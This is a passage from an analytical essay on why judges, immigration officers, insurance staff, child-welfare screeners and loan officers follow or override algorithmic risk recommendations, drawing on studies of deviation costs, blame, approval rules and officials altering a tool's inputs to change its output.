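Albright's low-risk test is good evidence that the new duty to mention the risk level doesn't account for the whole effect. It is much weaker evidence that the effort of giving a reason played no part. Giving a reason over the phone takes seconds, but a small fixed burden can tip a nearly balanced decision. Judges may also have found it hardest to justify money bail for the defendants in this test, since "flight risk" is an unconvincing description of someone who has never missed a hearing. A judge who used to set money bail for such people out of habit might have stopped because she had no reason to give. In one version of the abstract, Albright claims only that the results fit recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which would include the effort of giving a reason.

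Judges may also have deferred to the legislature. Their job is to apply statutes, and many may have thought that elected lawmakers were entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear. A judge who changed her practice for this reason would have done so even if no one could criticise her. Deference would produce the same rise as protection from blame, in the same cases and starting on the same day, so neither of Albright's designs can distinguish the two explanations.

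Comparing judges who have more and less to fear from blame would help show whether blame is why they follow the recommendation. If it is, a judge about to retire should respond less to the recommendation than one who faces an election, while the effort of overriding and respect for the legislature should affect both similarly.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election, and that their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards. The timing suggests that public scrutiny was the reason, since the algorithm was no more informative in those weeks and overriding it took no more work. But releasing a dangerous defendant before an election is politically risky whatever the algorithm recommends, so some of these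 judges may have become stricter with high-risk defendants in general. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra compliance doesn't seem to have made the public much safer.

### How long the effect lasted

Albright's data end in mid-2013, when Kentucky switched to another risk tool. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) used more than a million criminal cases and found that the 2011 law changed bail-setting considerably but raised pretrial releases only slightly. The difference isn't surprising, since some defendants pay money bail and go home anyway. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also increased.

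The changes then eroded as judges returned to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reported that release without money bail initially rose by 13 percentage points. *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, in Criminal Legal News, reported that more than half of that gain was gone by 2016. The Criminal Legal News article also reported that changes in the law had given judges more leeway to ignore the recommendations, so habit may not be the whole explanation.

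If protection from blame caused the early rise, it isn't obvious why the effect faded, because judges could still cite the legislature's recommendation in 2016. Perhaps judges found that the recommendation protected them less than they had hoped when a defendant they had released committed a crime. Or perhaps much of the early rise came from the attention a new law attracts. The fading alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but it means the 30–40% figure describes the first two years and not a permanent change.

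Judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations, according to an American Constitution Society brief on Kentucky and Virginia (2018). Kentucky's legislature gave all the state's judges the same recommendation, so the variation must come from the judges, their communities or their cases.

In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode the release recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Criminal Legal News describes the same pattern and quotes Stevenson's explanation that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. Judges could do this because the recommendation was easy to override. Fear of blame could contribute if judges expect more public anger when a Black defendant they released commits a crime,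 but the judges' own beliefs about risk could also explain the pattern.

Stevenson found that risk assessment had no effect on racial disparities, whereas the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says that Kentucky's tool increased them. The findings may differ partly because researchers measured different outcomes. Albright's earlier paper studied the first bail decision, and a wider racial gap there doesn't necessarily produce an equal gap in who is in jail a week later.

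### Removing the recommendation to release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made the opposite change in 2017, when it stopped its risk tool from recommending release. Officers use the tool when they decide whether to detain someone during deportation proceedings. Until then, it could recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor.

In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) used the suddenness of this change to study its effect. Releases fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. Officers followed the tool's detention recommendations only slightly less often than before, even though these must now have included many people the tool would once have recommended releasing.

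Before the change, an officer who released someone could often say that she had followed the tool. Afterwards, she had to go against a recommendation to detain or take the case to a supervisor. Releases fell by half, as one would expect if officers valued that protection. The change is also a better test than Kentucky of how officials act when the override is the choice that can go visibly wrong, because someone ICE releases can abscond or commit a crime.

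Hausman also found that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who departed from the tool to order a release, so supervisors may have caused part of the fall in releases. Officers may also have stopped proposing releases that they expected a supervisor to reject, in which case the need for permission discouraged overrides as well as the fear of future blame.

Albright points out that the risk predictions in ICE's tool changed at the same time as its recommendations, so Hausman's data can't be used to separate their effects. VICE, drawing on a Reuters investigation, reported that ICE altered the software to fit the Trump administration's "zero tolerance" stance on illegal immigration. Officers presumably heard about that stance in other ways too, so some might have detained more people even if the tool hadn't changed, because they understood what their superiors wanted.

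Hausman notes that ICE officers lack judges' prestige and independence. An officer's superiors can discipline her directly. If officers released fewer people mainly because they feared their superiors, a similar fall in releases would be less likely in a courtroom.

### Discipline for missing a target

Some employers are said to punish employees for departing from an algorithm even when no bad outcome has followed. The best-known allegations concern naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group. It handles rehabilitation care for people in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. A program called nH Predict forecasts how many days a patient will need in a nursing home. naviHealth's employees work for a private company, but they help decide who receives a publicly funded benefit.

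In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth had pressed its medical staff to cut off payments in line with the algorithm's calculations, according to KFF Health News's summary, *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege* (2023). InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* reports that STAT found internal documents in which managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected number of days. STAT wrote in its awards entry, published by the Online News Association, that employees who didn't follow the projections almost exactly could lose their jobs.

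The alleged target turned a forecast into a recommendation, and attached a penalty to departing from it.

An average target of this kind would leave little room for exceptions. If an employee is responsible for 50 patients with forecasts of 20 days each, the total is 1,000 days, and 1% of that is 10 days. If one patient needed three weeks more than the forecast, the employee could make that corrective override and still meet the target only by sending other patients home too soon.

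The penalty would also apply whether or not the employee was right about the patient. It would therefore act like a very large fixed cost, and could deter even an employee who was certain that the forecast was wrong.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict determines coverage. A spokesperson for Optum, naviHealth's parent company, described the tool as a guide that helps inform providers and families about the care a patient may need, and said that coverage decisions follow the government's criteria and the terms of the member's plan (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

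Patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed several of their claims but let them pursue two, for breaking its contracts with members and for failing to deal with them in good faith, Becker's reported. Later that year the judge refused to divide the exchange of evidence into stages. On 9 March 2026 the court granted all or part of the plaintiffs' requests for six of seven categories of documents, according to Becker's.

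The two sides in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026) were still arguing over procedure on 17 August 2026, when the plaintiffs filed their opposition to a motion to amend. They noted that UnitedHealth's March 2025 answer listed 23 defences but not the filed-rate doctrine, which limits challenges to prices that regulators have approved. The filing doesn't settle whether the allegations are true. A similar lawsuit against another insurer, Humana, also concerns nH Predict, and BenefitsPRO (2025) reported that a federal judge had allowed part of it to continue.

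STAT's reporting is good evidence that staff felt pressure, since it rests on internal documents as well as interviews. It doesn't measure how much the target changed their decisions. That would require comparing the gap between forecast and actual stays before and after the company introduced the target, or between employees under more and less pressure. The documents that UnitedHealth has to hand over may include such figures.

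### Whether jurors punish doctors who reject AI advice

Real lawsuits over overrides are rare and usually end in a settlement, so researchers have used hypothetical cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults, recruited in March 2020. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

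In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 with Americans and Germans. They also ran it with 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts to decide such cases. The table gives the average ratings from both studies by the treatment the patient received. A higher rating means less blame.

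| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI advised the other | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI advised the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | about 6.1 | 5.31 |

For the same dose and the same harm, Americans in 2020 rated the doctor 1.22 points lower if she had gone against the AI. The penalty was the same whether the dose was standard or unusual. By 2023 it had shrunk to 0.42. German adults penalised the doctor slightly for giving the standard dose against the AI's advice, but showed no detectable penalty for the unusual one. German doctors penalised her by about 0.8 points for the unusual dose, and their penalty for the standard dose could be due to chance.

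People seem to blame a doctor more for a bad outcome if she rejected a machine's advice. The fall between 2020 and 2023 is harder to interpret. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, but the fall may also reflect differences in the samples. The two teams recruited through different companies and excluded many participants for failing checks or not finishing (about a third of those who completed the 2020 survey, and nearly half of the Americans in 2023).

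A doctor deciding whether to follow the advice faces a different comparison, because rejecting it also changes the dose. Rejecting a recommendation for the standard dose means giving an unusual one, which lowered the American rating from 5.77 to 3.87 in the 2020 figures and from 5.45 to 4.74 in the 2023 figures. Rejecting a recommendation for the unusual dose means giving the standard one, which lowered the rating by only 0.54 in 2020 and by an amount too small to distinguish from zero in 2023.

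Following customary practice thus also offers some protection. A Kentucky judge who rejected a release recommendation and set her court's usual money bail was like the doctor who went back to the standard dose. If the public thinks as these jurors did, she faced little risk of blame, which may be one reason judges gradually returned to their old habits.

Radiologists have a similar problem when an AI system flags a scan and they see nothing wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants, who blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if the AI had found it. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said this could leave a radiologist worse off than without AI. That is the third premise of the argument about blame, the one the Kentucky data can't test.

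The same researchers found that the penalty depends on what else jurors know. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that telling mock jurors how often the AI made mistakes reduced the radiologist's perceived liability. In an experiment published in March 2026, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care if she had looked at the scan once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% if she had also examined it before the warning and reached the same conclusion both times.

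None of these participants heard opposing experts or argued with other jurors, and rating a stranger in a survey is easier than ruling against one in court. Judges and hotline staff also answer to different audiences. American judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so they have more reason to worry about voters and reporters, who may never learn how often the algorithm was wrong.

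The radiology results suggest how Ruth's county could reduce the blame she risks when she overrides the algorithm, without changing the algorithm itself. The county could publish how often families with a score of 16 turn out to need no help, and it could ask Ruth to record her own view before she sees the score. If she then closed the call and a child came to harm, she could show that she had judged the case for herself. But recording a view first would add a little work to every call, including those where her view matches the algorithm's recommendation.

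## When information and other factors outweigh the cost

A record of Ruth's own view would protect her only if she had good grounds for that view. She has good reason to override despite a deviation cost when she can get auxiliary information quickly, the algorithm hasn't already used it, it is strong enough to settle the case, and she can show it to other people. What she learned about the grandmother meets all four conditions. The phone call took a few minutes, and no county database showed that the grandmother had moved in. The grandmother's presence resolves the neighbour's worry that the children are alone, and anyone who doubts Ruth can ring the school.

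Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. Suppose Ruth has to decide today, but the only person who can explain a report is a social worker in another state who will be back on Thursday. The information exists, but Ruth can't get it in time.

In another case, Ruth reads in the family's file that three earlier investigations found nothing, and she lowers her estimate of the danger. But the model calculated its score from the same file. Unless the software processed the file incorrectly, Ruth has learned nothing new and is counting the investigations twice.

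New information can also be weak. An aunt's comment that the children seem well looked after might lower Ruth's estimate of the danger enough for her to close the call if she faced no blame for overriding the algorithm, but not enough for her to risk that blame.

Or a counsellor may tell Ruth in confidence that the mother has left a violent partner. Ruth is as sure of this as she would be from a police report, but she can't write it on the form without breaking the confidence, and she couldn't cite it at an inquiry.

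Speed, novelty and strength would matter even if overriding had no cost, because they determine whether Ruth has a reason to change her mind. Being able to show her evidence matters mostly because someone may ask for it.

### Douglas County, Colorado

Hotline staff in Douglas County had a lot of information and almost no formal cost of departing from a score. The Douglas County Decision Aide uses 460 items from child-welfare and public-benefit records to predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years, and gives a score from 1 to 20. The chance of removal was less than 5% for children with scores below 9 and 35% for those with a score of 20. The county introduced the tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomized trial, according to *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a web page by its developers, the Centre for Social Data Analytics.

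The county randomly assigned teams of caseworkers to see the score or not, and recorded some of their meetings on video for researchers. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 referrals, some of which went to teams that could see the score.

A team first spent an average of about three minutes reading the family's history, including the parents' court records. It then spent four and a half minutes reading the new report and three minutes discussing it. Teams with access to the score opened it only after this discussion and were supposed to weigh it before making their final decision. Staff had learned in training that the score didn't require them to do anything. The average referral took twelve minutes, which left less than two for the score and everything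 else.

Teams accepted scores that matched their view without questioning them. They mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. When a score contradicted their view, they usually looked for a flaw in the tool. One team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the family's past problems. Another closed a neglect referral, also scored 19, after noting that the boy had food and soap and had eventually made it home from school.

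Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between the score and the decision to investigate (p = 0.72), but the estimate is imprecise. By a rough calculation from their figures, a score ten points higher could have multiplied the odds of an investigation by as much as 1.8, or cut them by more than half. The estimate also doesn't measure the score's influence, since a team can ignore the score and still make a decision that agrees with it. The result is better evidence that the teams relied on different facts from the model.

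The transcripts give more direct evidence of influence. The researchers found only two decisions that changed after a team saw a high score, and both changes were towards investigating. In one, the team had meant to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of a child's cuts. In the other, the team had meant to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one caseworker uneasy, and the team asked the colleagues handling the open case to take on the new concerns.

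One team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a referral "because of the score". This deviation cost came from how the caseworkers imagined the supervisor would read the file, not from a rule. The team seems to have kept its decision, since this case isn't one of the two that changed.

The staff knew researchers were filming them, so they may have argued their cases more thoroughly than usual. The recordings also come from the tool's early months in a single county, when staff still thought of it as experimental.

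Comparing teams with and without the score is a better test, because access to it was random. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025) report the full trial's results in *Algorithms and Decision-making*. Eiermann and colleagues, summarising those results, write that caseworkers with access were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, but no less likely to close low-risk ones. They suggest that caseworkers may have become more worried about missing a child in danger. The trial and the transcripts both indicate that the score had a small effect, mostly making caseworkers more cautious.

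The order of events probably contributed to this, because a team saw the score only after it had reached a view that all its members could accept. Following a score that contradicted that view meant reopening the discussion, whereas ignoring it took a sentence. Teams in Douglas therefore had extra work when they followed a score they disagreed with, unlike supervisors in Allegheny, who had extra work when they departed from a high score.

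### Comparing Douglas with Allegheny

Allegheny staff investigated a larger share of high-scoring referrals after they began using the tool. In Douglas, where staff could close a high-scoring referral without special approval, the score changed few decisions. An approval rule that deters overrides could explain this contrast, but so could several other differences between the counties.

| | Allegheny, first version of the tool | Douglas, during the trial |
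| --- | --- | --- |
| Closing a high-scoring referral | A supervisor had to approve it and record reasons | No special requirement |
| When the people deciding saw the score | Supervisors saw it in the file before deciding | After the team had reached a view |
| Who decided | A screener recommended and a supervisor decided | A team, by consensus, with a possible review |
| Training | Brief instruction in running the tool, as staff later recalled it | A mandatory three-hour session |
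| Criminal records | Part of the score | Not part of the score, but open to the team |
| Period | August 2016 to November 2018 | From February 2019, for a year |

Criminal records gave the Douglas teams facts that the model lacked, so they had better grounds for departing from a score than Allegheny's staff did, regardless of how easy overriding was in each place. The teams could also check one another's reasoning and shared responsibility for the result, which might have made them more willing to trust their own judgement.

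Allegheny staff investigated high-scoring referrals at about the same rate whether or not the software fault had removed the label, which also suggests that the approval rule explains little of the contrast.

Scores have had larger effects elsewhere. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a randomized evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. Children with the highest predicted risk became more likely to receive services or enter foster care, while little changed for the others. The comparison with the Douglas teams is loose because they made different kinds of decisions. But the trial varied only access to the score, which suggests that an official who reads a score with the file may use it more than a team that sees it last.

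*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of 4,681 cases in which groups of child-protection workers were given the option of consulting a score. Access to the score reduced maltreatment-related hospital admissions, so it must have changed the workers' decisions in some way, even though they didn't have to read it.

The results from the two counties are therefore consistent with the approval rule having an effect, but they can't establish that it did. Douglas could have tested the rule by adding to its trial a third group of teams that saw the score and needed approval to close any referral scored 18 or more. Any difference between that group and the teams that only saw the score would have been due to the rule.

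### Interviews in Allegheny

In July 2021, researchers spent about 37 hours at Allegheny's hotline office, where they watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) and *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) both draw on these visits. Because both papers describe the same 13 people, their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

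Staff described many facts that the tool lacked or had wrong. In one case, the score was high mainly because the tool had counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The screener knew this, and staff closed the call. In another, the score was low, but a relative the tool hadn't counted was visiting the child and might have been dangerous, so staff sent an investigator. Both facts were new and quick to learn, and would be easy to explain in writing.

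Other knowledge is harder to defend. Separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly, which can raise the family's score. A screener who has spoken to both parents may recognise spite, but she can't document a motive as she can a prison sentence. She has the same difficulty when she suspects a caller has mistaken an unfamiliar custom for abuse.

Staff told the researchers that the tool overrated families with long records of public services, many of whom are Black, and that they adjusted for this. The county's figures are consistent with these accounts. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses corrected county data to compare the actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. That policy would have investigated 67.9% of Black children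 and 50.0% of white children. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 percentage points instead of 17.9. The figures show that staff departed from the scores in the direction they described, but they don't count overrides of an actual recommendation, because Allegheny never required staff to follow a cut-off of 15.

Good information didn't always outweigh the cost of overriding. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the label. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but several people thought the office had gone over an unspoken one in some months. A supervisor said that screeners sometimes ask whether they have to recommend an investigation when the score is high but the allegation is minor. The supervisor helps them think it through because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some staff admitted to agreeing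 with the score against their own judgement.

This pressure applies however a particular override turns out. If managers watch the monthly total, each override uses up part of an allowance, so a supervisor who has closed several labelled calls may save the next override for a clearer case.

Screeners could also feel this pressure on calls that the rule didn't cover. Kawakami and colleagues watched a screener see a high score and change a recommendation from closing to investigating, saying "I have to recommend it". The rule didn't require this, because the score was too low for the mandatory label. The same screener had said that the score had never changed a recommendation. Staff may therefore underestimate the tool's influence when they describe their own work.

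The designers intended the written explanation for an override to make staff reflect and to let them report errors in the tool. Staff found writing it tedious. Some thought nobody read their explanations, and others received replies explaining why the score had been right. Several stopped giving feedback, and staff believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before. If so, adherence may have risen because staff had given up on being heard, though the interviews can't establish how much it rose or whether familiarity with the tool also contributed.

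### Information that only seems new

An official can tell whether a fact is new only if she knows what the algorithm used, and few staff in either county did. The Douglas teams often assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, but the model didn't use criminal records. A team that dismissed a high score because of an old conviction would have been correcting an error the model hadn't made. A team that thought the score already reflected a recent assault conviction would have given that conviction too little weight.

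Allegheny's model has included broad categories of allegation since 2018, but several people there thought the type of allegation had little or no effect on the score. One screener told the researchers that allegations made no difference, then added neglect and drug use to a truancy case and saw the score go up. Staff also believed that more people on a report meant a higher score. This is true for parents and alleged perpetrators, but having more children on a report slightly lowers the score by itself.

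Such mistakes can lead to bad overrides. Suppose the family's records alone would put the danger at 0.5, and an allegation of mere truancy halves the odds. The model already includes the type of allegation, so its estimate is 0.33. Ruth believes the model lacks this information, so she halves the odds again and gets 0.20. If overriding has no cost, she closes the call, although the correct estimate of 0.33 is above her threshold of 0.25. A fixed cost of 0.5 would have stopped her by lowering her threshold to 0.125.

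Allegheny's managers told staff little about the model because they feared that staff would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. This secrecy makes it harder for staff to know whether an override corrects the score or double counts a fact the model has already used. If Ruth had a list of the records that go into the score, without their weights, she could see which facts the model already covers, but it would be harder for her to manipulate the score than if she had the full formula.

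Even when a fact is new, officials may be wrong to think it useful. The merchants in Kesavan and Kushwaha's field experiment knew their products but still lowered profits by overriding the tool as often as they did. The evidence from Allegheny is unclear. Cheng and colleagues first found that following the score alone would have matched later outcomes slightly more often than the staff's decisions did. With the corrected data, the score would have matched outcomes 48.4% of the time and the staff's decisions 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither had a clear advantage.

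### Workload

Busy officials have less time to look for auxiliary information, so they can be expected to follow the recommendation more often. Allegheny's hotline makes more than 80 decisions a day, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. If a team discussed each one for twelve minutes, as in Douglas, and we assume five people per team, the discussions would take about 80 hours of staff time a day. In a study by Kawakami and colleagues, one Allegheny screener reported usually following the tool more when in a hurry. This fits the prediction, but it is one person's account, and the study didn't measure how decisions changed on busy days.

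The workload of other people can have the opposite effect. Every recommendation to investigate creates work for a caseworker, and Allegheny's caseworkers sometimes complained to a supervisor about visits they considered pointless. The researchers saw this supervisor close a call with a score of 13 partly to spare caseworkers the visit. The supervisor also couldn't easily use the score to defend an investigation, because caseworkers never see it. A shortage of screeners should therefore increase adherence to "investigate", while a shortage of investigators should reduce it. A study that measured only the agency's overall workload could find no effect because these two effects had cancelled out.

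### Experience

Experienced officials can often get information faster and better judge its value. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) compared Allegheny's screeners and found that the decisions of less experienced staff matched the score more closely than those of senior staff who had worked there before the tool was introduced.

There are at least three explanations. New staff know less, so they have more to learn from the score. They may also have more to fear from a supervisor, or find it harder to write a convincing reason, which would make overriding more costly for them. Or senior staff may rely on habits they formed before there was a score. Researchers could test the last explanation by comparing screeners who joined shortly before August 2016 with those who joined shortly after. A few years later, both groups would have almost the same amount of experience,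 but only the first would have learned the job without the tool.

Experience doesn't guarantee that an official's extra information is good. A senior screener may have handled hundreds of reports involving feuding parents and still not know how many of the ones she dismissed were true, because she rarely learns what happened in those families afterward.

### Confidence

If McLaughlin and Spiess's model is right, officials should follow the algorithm most when they are unsure. All four supervisors and several of the screeners in Allegheny said they used the score this way. One screener, for example, worried about confusing a moral judgement with a real risk when a house was dirty. In Douglas, the team that changed its mind about the child's cuts had been unsure from the start.

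Persuasion would produce the same pattern, so the interviews don't show that a cost was responsible.

A score is also least persuasive when it falls in the middle of the scale. Allegheny's staff generally disregarded scores between about 10 and 14, and complained about them because these were the cases they wanted help with. A Douglas team that couldn't decide whether to investigate opened the score, saw an 8 and thought it didn't help. Yet the tool's figures put the chance of removal at less than 5% for any score below 9. These predicted rates appeared on the screen next to the score, but the teams discussed only the score itself, which runs from 1 to 20. They seem to have read an 8 as "a bit below average" when it meant that removal was unlikely.

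The highest scores are also easy to misread. Of every 100 children in Douglas with a score of 20, about 65 would not be removed within two years. A team that closed a referral with a score of 19 might therefore have accepted the forecast and still thought the family was among the majority whose children would not be removed.

### Disagreement over the goal

Some Allegheny staff objected to the tool because they saw their job as keeping children safe now, while the tool predicts what will happen over two years. No information about the family could settle that objection. A county official said in 2018 that getting screeners to trust the score was "a process". Kawakami and colleagues argue that distrust is only part of the explanation, because some staff would not have based the decision on long-term risk even if they had believed the forecast. Others thought long-term risk was worth considering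 but didn't know how much weight to give it.

One screener also objected that an investigation itself makes removal more likely, because only the county can remove a child. The model predicts removal among children whom the county investigates, so its output partly reflects what the agency tends to do. A more accurate model would predict the agency's actions better, but it still would not show whether the child is in danger.

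Staff may also accept the forecast but reject the recommended action. Cheng and colleagues describe a referral with a score of 20 about a child who was already in custody. The screener had expected a high score but recommended closing the call, because an investigation would do nothing for a child who was no longer at home.

A county can overcome a disagreement about goals more easily with blame than with paperwork. Suppose Ruth considers only the next month and thinks there is a 0.05 chance that a child will come to harm, while the county thinks there is a 0.4 chance of harm within two years. Both may be right. If an unnecessary investigation is a loss of 1 and a missed harm is a loss of 3, she expects a loss of 0.95 from investigating and 0.15 from closing the call. Only a fixed cost above 0.8, such as paperwork, would make her comply. But an inquiry would blame her for harm at any time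 in the two years. A blame cost of 2 adds 0.4 × 2, or 0.8, to the expected loss from closing, making the two choices equal. With any more blame, she would send an investigator to a family that, by her own standard, doesn't need one.

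## Avoiding the cost without an open override

Ruth can avoid both sending the investigator and filling in the form by changing the information the model scores. Suppose the referral also lists an uncle with a long record who has lived with the family. If she removes him, the model computes a new score of 14, the screen shows "close", and she closes the call with one click. The county then counts her as having followed the algorithm. The final record looks the same whether the uncle has moved out and she has corrected an error, or he still lives there and she has falsified the file.

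### Changing the inputs

Pretrial officers in Virginia interview defendants in jail, score their risk with a tool and send the court a recommendation to release or detain them. An officer who disagrees with the tool can override it by writing a short justification, but under state guidelines officers should not override more than 15% of its recommendations. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia. One officer had overridden the tool so often that the state questioned him.

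Another officer said they would "go back and play with it" when a defendant was close to the line between release and detention. The officer would change the answers on employment and drug use to see whether the recommendation changed. It usually didn't, but when it did, the officer sometimes kept the new answer if it seemed legitimate. Riley calls this an override, but it would be counted as adherence because the decision matches the final recommendation.

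The questions are open to interpretation, so an officer can switch definitions to change an answer without lying. In one Virginia agency, for example, one officer counted a defendant as employed at 20 hours of work a week, while a colleague required 30 and excluded odd jobs.

If the software keeps only the final answers, an auditor can check whether unusually many cases fall just on the preferred side of the cut-off, compared with the period before overriding became burdensome. If it keeps every version, the auditor can see which answers changed and whether the recommendation changed with them. One officer's account doesn't show how common it is to change answers to alter the recommendation, and the best measurements come from a bank.

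### Loan officers near a cut-off

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank between 2008 and 2010. Loan officers entered each applicant's details, and the software returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). It rejected everyone rated worse than a cut-off. Officers couldn't override a rejection, but they could change the entries and request another rating. The bank's official records kept only the last attempt. A little-used system stored every attempt, but officers generally didn't know about it.

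In one case, an officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900, and the software rejected the application. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then entered debts of €19,000, saw the application fail again, went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

The bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009. Before then, officers made an average of 2.09 attempts on applications first rated 14, which passed, and 3.23 on those first rated 15, which failed. Afterwards the jump moved to the new cut-off, with 1.93 attempts at a first rating of 11 and 2.76 at 12.

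Honest officers might also recheck an application after a rejection, so Berg and colleagues looked at who repaid. If the changes had only made the data more accurate, loans with the same final rating should have defaulted about equally often. But under the old cut-off, 12.15% of loans with a final rating of 14 defaulted if the officer had made more than two attempts, compared with 7.09% of the others. Under the new cut-off, the figures for a final rating of 11 were 10.11% and 7.83%. For loans rated two grades better than each cut-off, the number of attempts made almost no difference. Default rates were also higher when officers re-entered the data quickly.

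These officers had a motive that Ruth lacks, because their bonuses depended on how much they lent and not on whether customers repaid. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the later version of the study, estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Because of this difference in motive, the size of the effect can't be applied to a child-protection hotline, though the same method of detecting it can be used there.

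Officers made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account activity that officers couldn't change. A county could similarly take more of its inputs straight from databases. But then Ruth couldn't correct the databases' mistakes and would need more open overrides.

### When a change is a correction

Officials may regard some of these changes as good practice. Hannah-Moffat, Maurutto and Turnbull (2009), in *Negotiated Risk*, interviewed 71 criminal justice professionals about risk tools in Canada. Practitioners used their discretion to soften what they saw as the tools' discriminatory effects. They also liked the tools' apparent objectivity, because it made decisions easier to defend to the public. Someone who holds both views has a reason to answer the form generously rather than openly override the score, since she can then reach the decision she thinks is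 fair and still use the score to justify it.

The Virginia officer who accepted 20 hours of work a week didn't care whether the defendant paid tax on the wages, because he thought the question was really about whether work gave the defendant's week some structure. He may have been right, and his answers may have predicted missed hearings better than his colleague's.

Even truthful corrections can distort the scores if officials make them in only one direction. Ruth might check whether the uncle has moved out when the score is 16 and she wants to close the call, but not when it is 14. Every change she makes is accurate, but she doesn't correct the errors that suit her, so the calls she closes have scores that are too low on average. One-sided checking could also explain some of the bank's extra defaults, even if no officer entered a false figure.

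To distinguish false entries from one-sided checking, an auditor could have someone else score a random sample of cases from the original documents, including cases that nobody changed. False entries would show up in the changed cases, while one-sided checking would leave uncorrected errors that mostly favour what the official wanted.

### Higher adherence, same decisions

Suppose a county receives 1,000 calls a month, and the tool recommends investigating 600 and closing 400. Staff close 200 of the 600 and follow every other recommendation, so adherence is 80%. The county then introduces Ruth's form. The mix of calls is the same the next month, and staff again want to close 200 that the tool recommends investigating. They change the inputs on 140 until the tool recommends closing them, fill in the form for 50, and investigate the other 10.

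| | Before the form | After the form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final recommendation is "investigate" | 600 | 460 |
| Closed against that recommendation | 200 | 50 |
| Recorded adherence | 80% | 95% |
| Families investigated | 400 | 410 |
| Decisions that match the first recommendation | 80% | 81% |

Recorded adherence has risen by 15 points, but only 10 decisions in 1,000 have changed. A manager who saw only the third row might conclude that the form had made staff follow the tool's recommendations more often, or that staff had come to trust the tool.

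The county would have investigated 550 families whether the form had deterred staff from making all 150 missing overrides or the score had persuaded them about those 150 calls. It can therefore use the number of investigations to detect altered inputs, but not to tell persuasion from deterrence. The test also fails where a shortage of investigators fixes the total, as it may have done in Allegheny. The county would then have to compare decisions with the first recommendation, which it can do only if the software saves it.

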